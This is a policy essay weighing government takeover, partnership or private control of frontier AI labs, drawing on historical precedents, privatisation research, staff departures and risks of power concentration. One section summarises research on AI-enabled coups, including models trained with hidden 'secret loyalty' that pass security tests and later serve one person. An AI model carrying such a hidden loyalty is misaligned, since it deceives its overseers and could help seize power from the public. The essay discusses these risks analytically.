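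Warp Speed is the best precedent for close partnership, but it shows only that partnership can help companies do faster what they already want to do. Pfizer and Moderna wanted to sell vaccines and the government wanted to buy them. AI security often requires a company to delay a profitable model or keep it from customers. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration had the legal power to hold back a vaccine, however much the government had spent on it. American AI testers have no such power over models.

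### What economists find about state ownership

Economists have compared thousands of state-owned and private companies. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) surveys this research and concludes that private firms are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones, and that companies usually improve after a government sells them. One of the best-known studies it covers (Megginson, Nash and van Randenborgh, 1994) followed 61 companies in 18 countries. Average profit rose from 5.5% of sales in the three years before privatisation to 8% in the three years after, and average employment did not fall.

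Part-ownership may be no better than full ownership. *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (Boardman and Vining, 1989) compared the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States. Companies with both state and private owners performed no better than fully state-owned ones and were often less profitable. One plausible reason is that managers had to satisfy two sets of owners who wanted different things. This is a reason for caution about the half stakes in the Sanders bill, but it is much weaker evidence against a 5% stake.

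These comparisons can mislead because governments don't choose at random which companies to take over or sell. They often rescue failing firms, and they prefer to sell the ones that investors will pay well for. Suppose a government owns ten companies, five with profit margins of 8% and five with margins of 2%, and sells the better five. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that the private firms' margins were four times as high, even though ownership had no effect. Gupta, Ham and Svejnar (2008) found this kind of selection in the Czech Republic, where the government sold more profitable firms first.

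Comparing companies before and after privatisation avoids this problem but creates another, because governments often fix a company before selling it. Dewenter and Malatesta (2001), in *State-Owned and Privately Owned Firms*, also found that government firms were less profitable, but when they followed companies through privatisation, much of the improvement came before the sale. That suggests a determined government can improve a company it owns, at least when it plans to sell it.

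In *The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2006) dealt with selection more carefully. They used long records for nearly all the manufacturing firms that were originally state-owned in four countries, and allowed for each firm's growth trend before privatisation. Majority privatisation raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, and lowered it by about 3% in Russia. Sales to foreign investors produced larger gains in all four countries. Private ownership therefore seems to raise productivity in many places, but the effect depends heavily on who the new owners are and on the institutions around them.

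Mühlenkamp (2015), however, reviewed the evidence in *From State to Market Revisited* and argued that it does not show private firms to be more efficient than truly comparable state ones. *Efficiency of French Privatizations* followed a sample of privatised French firms over seven years and did not find the usual improvement.

On balance, the evidence still favours private ownership for companies that sell to customers in competitive markets, though by less than the early surveys suggested. It is of limited use for judging AI labs, because nearly all of these studies examine privatisations, whereas nationalisation would bring a successful private company under state control. The studies also measure profit and productivity. A government that took over a lab to stop a dangerous release might accept lower profits in exchange for safety, and by those measures the takeover would count as a failure.

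### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

| Case | Main customers | Pace of technical change | What the government took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | American shippers and passengers, with the war effort first | Slow | Control of track, engines and cars |
| Telephones | American homes and businesses | Moderate | Control on paper, with the old managers in charge |
| Atomic bomb | The US government | Very fast | Nothing at first; it paid for new plants |
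| France | Buyers at home and abroad | Slow in steel, fast in computers | Ownership of working companies |
| Warp Speed | Governments | Fast | Nothing; it signed contracts |
| Frontier AI | Businesses and the public worldwide, and governments | New models within months | Possibly weights, leases and staff contracts |

The closest parallel with AI is that governments relied on the industry's own experts. McAdoo needed railway managers, Burleson needed AT&T and the Army needed DuPont. A government that took over Anthropic or OpenAI would also depend on the people already there, because few officials know how to train a frontier model. Taking control let governments set new goals and override competition between companies, but it did not give them expertise they had lacked.

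Most of the Manhattan Project's wartime budget paid for enormous plants, much as most of a frontier AI lab's spending commitments pay for computers. Governments can be good at this kind of investment because they can borrow cheaply, provide land and power, and wait for results.

AI companies depend on customers who can switch to another supplier, which was not true of the atomic bomb project or the American railways. The government was the bomb's only buyer and also paid for the project, and an American factory that disliked the government's railway service in 1918 could not ship its goods on a foreign railway. Anthropic's disputed Pentagon agreement, even at its full $200 million, would pay for about five days of the computing capacity the company rents from SpaceX alone. If a takeover drove commercial customers away, taxpayers would have to replace the lost revenue or accept a much smaller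 lab.

A government could limit this damage by leaving the commercial business alone and taking over only the most dangerous work, as the Atomic Energy Commission eventually did when it licensed civilian reactors and kept control of weapons. That is harder with AI, because the same model can write a company's software and attack its network. Reactors and weapons both use enriched uranium, but power stations normally use uranium that is much less enriched, and officials can measure enrichment precisely. Nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous a model is.

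Railway technology changed so little during 26 months of government control that the government could return much the same industry it had taken. An AI lab would need to replace its models several times over the same period, and if it only kept its existing models running, it would soon have little worth returning. This fits Janson and Yoo's view that governments do best with stable technology.

The Manhattan Project is an awkward exception, since it went from the first controlled chain reaction to a working bomb in less than three years. But it had a single, clearly defined goal, a huge budget, and contractors who tried several ways of producing fissile material at once. Warp Speed had much the same advantages. Both projects had a clear end point, a working bomb or a working vaccine, whereas an AI project would have to keep deciding what to build next and when to stop. Governments seem able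 to manage rapid invention towards a fixed target, but the five cases give much less reason to think they can manage a technology with no obvious finishing point.

The 1946 monopoly also depended on physical material. Uranium and plutonium are heavy, scarce and hard to produce, so a government could own and track the country's entire supply. A country that knew how a bomb worked still had to build plants like those at Oak Ridge or Hanford to produce them. The Soviet Union had good spies inside the project and still needed four years after the war to test its own bomb. By contrast, a thief who copied a model's weights would need only computers to run it.

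Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, and a president might already be able to reserve them for a government project. But to control them as completely as it once controlled fissionable material, the government would need a much broader law than the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Almost nobody outside the government had any plutonium when Congress passed that act, whereas private companies around the world already own millions of AI chips and use them for ordinary business.

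The cases also differ in how the emergency ended. In 1918 Congress tied the return of the railways to a peace treaty, and the telephone law had a similar limit. Burleson and McAdoo both wanted more time and did not get it. The atomic monopoly had no end date, and Congress took eight years to let private companies own reactors, 18 to let them own fuel, and more than half a century to give up enrichment. Nothing like a peace treaty would mark the end of the danger from AI, which might increase as long as the models improve. If Congress wants a takeover of AI companies to be temporary, it will need to put an end date in the law and require a new vote to extend it.

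## Whether a company under government control would keep its lead

John Allard's early 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* argues that a government could take over a leading lab and end up with a mediocre one, partly because researchers could leave for competitors. They could do so within days, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from working for a rival. The managers who ran America's railways for the government in 1918 had fewer options because there was hardly any other railway to work for.

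Allard, a software engineer at OpenAI, wrote after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and imagines what might have happened if officials had kept pushing. He calls this a thought experiment and says he invented the specifics. He leaves the law aside, assuming that a determined enough government can change it. People who work at AI labs have an interest in officials believing that labs fail under pressure, but they also know how the work gets done.

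### Allard's scenario

1. The Pentagon forces Anthropic to supply an existing model without the disputed restrictions. Within three months that model is no longer among the best.
2. The Pentagon demands the latest Claude and gets it. But the model itself refuses some tasks, such as requests that look like automated killing or domestic surveillance, because Anthropic trained it that way.
3. Officials order a version without the refusals. Anthropic replies that no such product exists and that the Pentagon cannot even specify it, but eventually has to make one.
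4. Staff stop working late and write more cautious memos. The new version takes twice as long as usual.
5. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, probably starting with specialists in alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Managers reorganise their teams, and the delays spread.
6. Investors start to fear a seizure. The company's valuation falls, and it struggles to raise money for the computing it has promised to buy.
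7. Anthropic's failure would hurt its suppliers and shareholders, so the government guarantees its commitments and takes board seats in return. It also brings more reporting and more classified work, and the security clearances divide the staff.
8. Employees' shares have lost value, so those who stayed for the money leave as well. Customers switch to better products. The government now controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

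Each of the five steps after the third is a prediction that depends on the one before, so the full sequence can be unlikely even if every step is plausible. If each had an 80% chance of following, all five would happen about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is an invented figure, and a lab could lose its lead without a financial crisis.

### What officials could not seize

The scenario assumes that a few departures would do a lot of damage. Allard attributes this to the lack of a dependable recipe for a better model. Researchers choose the settings for a training run partly by intuition, hope that trends from smaller runs will continue, and often can't explain why an experiment worked. Much of what they know, such as which results to distrust and how to keep a fragile system running, has never been put into words, so employees could not pass it on even if a court ordered the company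 to hand over its files.

Other fields have the same problem. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them managed it from written sources alone, and every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Allard goes through six things a government could do to get a capable and obedient lab, and expects each to disappoint.

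| Government action | What it could gain | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Move chips, power or data centres to a more willing lab | Computing capacity, within weeks if the machines already exist | The other lab must be able to use it, and new chips can take years to arrive |
| Transfer model weights, data and methods | A copy of the current model | Methods may suit only the original lab's designs, and the best know-how is unwritten |
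| Offer loans, contracts or legal protection | A more cooperative company | Audits and classified work slow the company down |
| Take board seats or replace the chief executive | Formal control | Researchers can leave, or stay and do the minimum |
| Use visas and clearances to steer staff | Influence over foreign researchers | Investors and staff may take fright across the whole industry |
| Write rules that favour one lab | Slower competitors | The favoured lab gets no better |

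Anthropic takes the visa threat seriously. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, the company's prospectus lists visa decisions that could affect its employees among its political risks. Such pressure might keep some people in a job they would rather leave, but it might also lead others to join a lab in another country.

Unwritten know-how can still be taught, and AI companies teach it quickly. Calvin French-Owen recalls spending just over a year at OpenAI while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people, by the end of which he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues (reported in Willison 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, by thezvi's reading of the prospectus, and its revenue per employee implies that it had roughly 2,000 a year earlier. Most of its staff are therefore newcomers, yet it has remained at the frontier. A lab could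 probably replace three or four senior people, with some delay, but if most of its experienced researchers left together, few would remain to teach the others.

Allard thinks delay is unusually harmful in AI because success leads to further success in three ways. People use the best models most, and their requests and complaints help the company train the next one. Their payments, and the investment that follows, pay for chips and researchers. A model that is good at programming also helps the company's own engineers build its successor sooner, which he considers the most important of the three. His example is a press report that staff at xAI were writing software with Claude until Anthropic cut off their access. Any of these effects could also work in reverse, leaving a lab that has a weaker model with less data, less money and slower engineers.

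### Who left in 2026

Nobody forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, so the scenario as a whole remains untested. But researchers did have to decide whether to stay at companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reported that at least two senior people resigned from OpenAI soon after it agreed to classified work. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware, blamed the contract. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, went to Anthropic, though he said he admired the people there and wanted to return to hands-on research. Another 37 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

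Google lost staff after it signed a classified agreement in April. Turner, who worked on AI safety, left in June and describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he campaigned against the deal from inside the company. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, followed in October, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. So did Sofia Liguori, a research engineer. Her case is the closest to Allard's slowdown. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the deal.

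These cases fit Allard's account of how staff would react, and Turner's case fits Allard's guess that safety researchers would be among the first to leave. But they involve only a handful of people at very large companies, and nobody has measured how much research was lost. They also didn't change Google's decision to accept classified work. In 2018, Google abandoned Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, after about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it. In April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Google to refuse classified work, and it signed an agreement to do the work within hours, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). OpenAI had already agreed to such work, so a refusal by Google would have done less to keep AI out of classified systems than it might have in 2018.

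Staff might react differently to compulsion, because OpenAI and Google chose to sign. If the government forced their company to comply, they could blame the government and remain at the company out of loyalty to their colleagues. Anthropic's refusal made it more attractive to some researchers, but that is weak evidence of what they would do if it had to give in.

Money alone does not reliably persuade AI researchers to move or make them work as a team. In 2025 Meta offered researchers at rival labs pay packages, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei said that Anthropic refused to match the offers and lost only two employees to Meta, while OpenAI lost "several dozen". But he was speaking to investors, and OpenAI was the larger company. Allard adds that Meta had still not caught up with the leading American labs when he wrote, although its recruits had been there for less than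 a year.

### Pay and the national laboratories

The ordinary federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year. Schneier and Sanders propose moving AI researchers to civil-service pay after a market crash, when the researchers might have fewer alternatives. In the present market, most of the best researchers would have much better offers elsewhere.

A lawful takeover could also make it easier for staff to leave. Employees who own shares would be compensated like other owners, so many researchers would receive a large sum just as their employer changed. Allard says a surprising number of the most important researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

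The government could pay people to stay. If a lab had 200 researchers it could not replace, paying each $10 million a year would cost $2 billion, or about 3% of the purchases and leases that Anthropic has due within twelve months. Congress could afford that, but it would have to defend paying public employees 50 times the top ordinary government salary.

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who has worked at a national laboratory and in industry, doubts that higher pay would be enough. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) calls the workforce the biggest hurdle and rejects the idea that government need only spend more. He also dismisses the hope that government could hire "more affordable mission-driven staff" in *The national security case for public AI*, another review. Anthropic's example supports him on the second point, since its staff are devoted to its mission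 and very well paid. But these are one engineer's opinions, and he gives no figures on how many people the laboratories lose.

The national laboratories show that public research does not require paying scientists on civil-service scales. Contractors run most of the laboratories and employ the scientists, so a government that took over an AI company could keep the company as the employer without changing its salaries.

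Government laboratories have a mixed record of retaining staff. Los Alamos lost its director, Robert Oppenheimer, and most of its wartime staff within about a year of Japan's surrender. It recovered and later designed the first American hydrogen bomb. No other American laboratory was ahead of it in bomb design during those first years, so it had time to rebuild. An AI lab that lost most of its staff would not have that time unless the government had also taken over its competitors.

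### Investors and customers

Anthropic's estimated value rose after its public dispute with the government, although Allard had expected such fights to frighten investors even before officials seized anything. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* puts the company's estimated value at $965 billion in May 2026, about three months after the dispute. When Anthropic published its prospectus in October, people familiar with the plans expected the listing to value it at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

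Customers didn't leave either. The number of customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. This growth came despite an export order in June that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, as Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reported. Government contracts supply less than 1% of the company's revenue, so losing them did little direct harm.

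The government would also have had little chance to offer a rescue. According to Mint, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, almost twice the cost of the purchases and leases due within twelve months. But that is only about 15% of its total commitments, so a lasting loss of investors' confidence could still ruin the company. OpenAI, whose losses deepened in the second quarter, would probably feel that pressure sooner.

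This is good evidence that a lab can survive official hostility, but weaker evidence about a takeover. The Commerce Department soon lifted the export order, and investors could reasonably expect Anthropic to remain independent. Investors would have to value a company differently if officials chose its products.

There is better evidence for the last step in the scenario, in which a weaker model leads to lost business. The prospectus says that new models drive usage and revenue, and that Anthropic must keep releasing them to stay competitive. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi considers disappointing by the company's own standards. He attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's models. If customers respond that quickly to an ordinary run of unpopular models, a government-run lab could not expect to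 keep its customers after falling six months behind. The risk is greater because five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

### When AI does the research

Allard's scenario assumes that labs depend on people who can quit, but he notes that the labs are trying to end this dependence. A lab that needs 200 particular researchers is hard to coerce. If 15 executives supervised largely automated research, the lab would be more like a defence contractor, and governments know how to pressure executives. He thinks the most likely long-term outcome is that the government waits until it can take control without driving away anyone it needs.

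Anthropic has moved some way towards using AI to improve AI. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan.

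These figures come from a company that was selling shares, and they measure code rather than research. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time, and choosing experiments and interpreting the results takes the other half. If AI did all the coding instantly, the project would take half as long, and all the remaining time would be spent on human judgement. A good researcher would then be worth more, and competitors would pay more to hire one. Anthropic's headcount also more than doubled in a year, which suggests that the company is not yet learning to do without people. For now, automation may well have strengthened the position of the best researchers.

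That would change if AI could also choose the experiments and judge the results. Much of the know-how would then be in model weights, instructions and logs, which officials can copy. But the automated researchers might refuse the same work that Allard imagines Claude refusing. A government that wanted them to design weapons would then need someone to retrain them, and the people best able to do that might already have resigned.

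Waiting until AI makes researchers replaceable has a serious drawback for anyone who wants a government-run project on security grounds, because that is the AI they most want the state to control before it exists.

### One company or all of them

How long a seized lab stays ahead of its rivals depends on the size of its lead and how much it slows down. If it is *L* months ahead and then works at a fraction *s* of its rivals' speed, they catch up after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. Allard says the leading American labs overtake one another within weeks, and he put their lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026. The table applies the formula to leads of one month and seven months.

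| Slowdown at the seized lab | One month ahead of an American competitor | Seven months ahead of Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | 70 months |
| 25% | 4 months | 28 months |
| 50%, as in Allard's scenario | 2 months | 14 months |

The formula assumes that rivals keep a steady pace, but if the government nationalised only one company, the others would probably speed up, since they could hire its researchers and win its customers. The nationalised company would then fall behind within months, and the frontier would move to companies the government did not control.

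If the government nationalised all the American frontier AI companies, researchers could not leave for another American one. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should we nationalize AI development*, proposes banning private work on very large models and hiring the researchers who lose their jobs. Many would probably accept, at least if the pay were good, because the alternatives would be a foreign lab, a different kind of work or retirement. But the government could not make them work as hard as they do now, and if its lab slowed down, it would have no American competitor to compare it with. Allard notes that officials can see test scores and compliance records much more easily than how quickly a lab turns ideas into models.

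The lead would therefore suffer least if the government took over every company after AI had automated most of the research, and most if it seized a single company now. However, a political quarrel is likely to lead the government to target a single company, as the Pentagon did when it threatened Anthropic in February.

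## Whether government or company control is more open to abuse

A government takeover of every frontier company after AI had automated most of the research might best preserve America's lead, but it would also be the option most open to abuse. A few officials would control the country's best AI, and they would no longer need many people's cooperation to use it.

### How AI could help a leader seize power

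On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Enough members got inside to vote the declaration down, and he withdrew it within about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the declaration's defeat partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

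Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, a leader would need only the systems' obedience. The paper describes three routes to a coup:

- **Open loyalty:** A head of state or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey that one person.
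- **Secret loyalty:** Someone inside an AI project trains its models to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. Military robots that ran on such a model could pass every security test and still join a coup later.
- **Exclusive access:** A small group keeps to itself AI that outperforms people at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and uses it to gain power until a coup is possible.

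A president is best placed to replace soldiers and officials, while an AI company's executives are best placed to build a hidden loyalty into its models. A government-run project would put both opportunities under one chain of command.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, and AI cannot yet do most of a soldier's work. But a leader might not need a fully automated army. Yoon sent only a few hundred soldiers to the parliament building, so a small force of obedient machines might be enough if the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. Bostrom adds that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and intelligence analysis, which would help a leader find opponents before they organised.

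### Whether a merger would concentrate power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether the United States and its allies should merge their AGI work. It concludes that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies but would also concentrate power, and that the effects on theft and on the race with China could be good or bad. Forethought, a research organisation, also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works are not independent.

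A single project might reduce racing less than it appears to, because regulation could also restrain separate companies and teams inside the project might still compete. Companies also have reasons to compete on safety, for example by examining each other's systems or publishing safety research. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend against theft and more money to defend them, but attacks on it might be more determined and come sooner. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect.

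The arguments about power count more clearly against a merger. A merger would remove the outsiders who have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing at a lab. It would also end the commercial pressure to sell the best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI than the project. Because a president has limited time, the White House could involve itself more deeply in one project than in five.

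A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. It could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. Forethought considers such safeguards less dependable than competition. A government can repeal a rule whenever it likes, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses customers. The same doubt applies to Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed civilian board, since a project with enormous power might ignore the board.

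Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", though it calls this very uncertain. It would change its mind if a central project were the only way to keep models secure, or if regulation could not restrain racing between companies. The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. The researchers put the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thought the risk was much higher could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a single project.

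Having several projects also means having more leaders who might try to seize power. If each of four projects has the same small chance of an attempt as a single project would, an attempt is about four times as likely overall. Four projects are then safer than one only if rivals cut an attempt's chance of success to less than a quarter of what it would be without them. That seems achievable while the rivals' models are nearly as good, but much harder once one company is far ahead.

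Forethought suggests limiting the leading company's advantage. A law could require the company to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also require the company to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing (computing power adjusted for better methods).

### How Congress paid for a bomb it did not know about

Bostrom doubts that a national AI project would necessarily stay under democratic control, and cites the Manhattan Project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that it existed, and they received little information. Vice-president Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

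In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million for the Manhattan Project, roughly $12 billion in today's money. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, officials and a few leaders hid the money in an innocuous clause, and only eight legislators knew its purpose.

Members of Congress who asked questions made little progress. In June 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating war production, asked about a plant near Pasco, Washington, that turned out to be the Hanford plutonium works. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Congressman Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military spending, complained when officials refused him details. Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, the project's commander,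 went to see him. Patterson told Engel that it had been "indiscreet" to dictate his letter on the subject to a stenographer.

About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but the public learned of it only when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. There were more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. The secrecy kept most of Congress from learning about the project, but it did not stop Soviet spies from getting the bomb's design.

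The Manhattan Project is strong evidence that a president can hide a huge programme from the legislators who fund it, but not that the president will turn it against the public. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission within a year of the war's end. The war had also made legislators unusually willing to accept secrecy. Both houses have since created intelligence committees, although the law still lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight members of Congress.

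A government could not hide the existence of frontier AI today, since millions of people use it and the data centres are enormous. It could more easily hide what its newest model can do. A few hundred researchers might know its capabilities, and their number would fall as AI did more of the research.

### The danger from executives and founders

Company leaders have no public mandate. American presidents face elections and term limits, and Congress can impeach them, but no election can remove Elon Musk from SpaceX or Mark Zuckerberg from Meta.

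Bostrom suggests that special share classes that keep founders in control could preserve a company's original mission after it sells shares to the public. But these shares would also protect a founder who had abandoned the mission. That danger is greater at SpaceX, where one man decides, than at Anthropic, where the founders have to agree among themselves and share control with a trust.

A stock market listing gives outsiders some protection. Disclosure rules, whistleblower provisions and exposure to lawsuits, which Bostrom counts among the disadvantages of listing for an AI company, all make misconduct harder to hide. But disclosure rules exist mainly for investors. They require a company to reveal what might affect its share price, which need not include everything it does with an unreleased model.

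A company could use its best model for months before anyone outside knew what the model could do, perhaps to hack competitors, manipulate politicians or build an even better model. Amodei addressed part of this problem in a second essay on pacing AI at the end of November 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that he wants compulsory risk assessments for models that companies use only internally. He also suggests a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop the next one. He wants to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement or understanding, but the delay would also limit how far a company could pull ahead in secret.

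David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, calls Anthropic's plan regulatory capture. He says its draft rules would apply to models trained with a hundredth of the computing power used for today's best models. Only large labs, not smaller developers, could afford the audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei says the rules would fall only or disproportionately on frontier companies. If Sacks is right about the threshold, it should be higher, because a law meant to restrain the leading companies would also protect them from competitors.

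### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI has changed its structure several times, which makes it a useful test of promises that companies make about themselves. In 2019 it created a business under its nonprofit and capped investors' profits, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring that October kept the nonprofit in control but removed the profit caps.

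The company abandoned a promise about money once it needed more investment, but kept a promise about control when state officials took an interest. This is a reason to put important promises into law or into agreements that an outsider can enforce.

Legal control may not be enough either. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of them had shares whose value depended on the company's survival. They protected an executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him, although staff are often described as a check on executives.

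### Altman and Brockman on competition

TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reported in August 2026 that Altman himself feared a few powerful companies would dominate AI. In September he named concentrated power and a loss of control over AI as the two biggest risks, according to Revell (2026) in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*.

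On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition is part of the answer because it drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". They want many companies to succeed rather than one. They also want shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before any company passes each new threshold. They say a careful company would otherwise fall behind, and that OpenAI's own pause in September came at "a real competitive cost".

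OpenAI has an obvious interest in opposing both a government takeover and a single winner, since it was not the most valuable AI company when the argument was made. It is still a good argument against a lab hoarding its best model, because customers could buy from another lab, whose engineers could investigate suspicious behaviour. Rising costs need not end this competition. Forethought points out that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue and both cover their costs.

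Competition makes it harder for any one company to dominate the public, but it helps much less when the government abuses its power, because officials can more easily get round a company's refusal when there are other suppliers. Bostrom notes that if one company declines to build something harmful, a competitor may build it. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude, and a government could keep looking until it found a company that set no limits.

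For competition to protect people, they must also be able to tell when one company is pulling ahead. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, over time. If every lab published this for unreleased models too, outsiders might notice a hidden lead. Portfolio reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, published his own models' results the same day but told Axios that perplexity alone is not enough.

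### Which checks survive

The table compares a takeover of all the frontier labs with private control and with a partnership that includes several companies.

| Check | Takeover | Private control | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Weak, because no lab is left to sue the government | Good against official pressure, but poor against secret misuse by a company | Good if the company can afford to anger its partner |
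| Congress | Controls the budget, if it knows what it is funding | Can pass laws and investigate, but does not control the company's income | Can pass laws and investigate, if officials disclose the terms |
| Rival companies | None in the United States | A few | A few, unless they merge into a joint venture |
| Staff refusal | Weak, because there are few other employers and secrecy laws apply | Fairly good while labs need their researchers | Fairly good, though secrecy laws bind staff with clearances |
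| Auditors | Officials whom the president may be able to dismiss | Often chosen and paid by the company | Best if neither partner can dismiss them |
| Rules built into models | The government can retrain the model | The company can retrain the model | Either partner can retrain a copy it holds |

A takeover would weaken the courts more than any other check on abuse. Anthropic won in court in California because it was separate from the government and had the money and motive to sue. The head of a government lab would be very unlikely to sue the president. Citizens could try to sue, but in 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to monitor them. Victims of a secret AI system might have the same difficulty.

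Government auditors need job security to be independent. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. A company can likewise decline to renew the contract of an auditor it appoints. Bank examiners are better protected from the banks they inspect because they work for the government, but that leaves them exposed to pressure from the president.

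As AI took over staff's work, their refusal to cooperate would become a weaker safeguard under every arrangement. Rules built into the models could partly replace it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to adopt rules against misuse, enforce them and audit models for secret loyalties. Soldiers' refusal to help with a coup depends on individual courage, but if a model refused, every copy of it would too. However, anyone who holds the weights can train the refusal away, so people outside the project need to check that it is still there.

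Because of the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a company that sells to the Pentagon might also risk exclusion if it trained its model to refuse unlawful orders. Congress could remove that risk by specifying which orders a military model must refuse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one model would then not extend to all of them, and one company's model could inspect another's. This is possible under private control or partnership, but a takeover that merged the labs would make it much harder.

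### Whether partnership keeps two checks or joins two powers

Bostrom believes the two vetoes in his model, the company's and the government's, could also make extreme concentrations of power less likely. He expects a company embedded in ordinary civil society to be more open than a project run by the security services.

His argument works best when each side has something the other lacks. The company has the model and the people who can change it, while the state has the army, the police and the power to prosecute. A president who wanted to use the model against opponents would need the company's help, and an executive who wanted to seize power would have to overcome the state. Neither check offers protection if the president and the executive want the same thing.

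A company must also be free to use its veto. Anthropic earns little from government contracts, so it could refuse the Pentagon more easily than a company that depended on the state. Once officials have a copy of the weights on a classified network, the company can still withhold future models and support, but it can no longer veto how they use that copy.

Partnership could weaken Congress's control over spending. A president who ran a national project would have to ask Congress for enormous sums every year, although the Manhattan Project shows how little Congress might learn about what it was funding. If a company built the same system with investors' money, Congress would not have to approve the spending. If the government's contract with the company were also classified, the president would have the benefits of a government project with less need to justify it.

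Musk's time in government comes closest to an example of government and company power joining. For about four months in 2025, he ran xAI while leading a White House cost-cutting effort whose staff gained access to records at many federal agencies. He and Trump fell out publicly about a week after he left. Such alliances can therefore be short, but the quarrel came too late to check anything he had done in office.

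## How a takeover would affect rivalry with China

Supporters of a government-run project often accept some risk of abuse at home because they think a Chinese lead in superintelligence would be worse. They expect a national project to keep the United States ahead, while critics expect it to provoke China into starting its own project or sabotaging the American one.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

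Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

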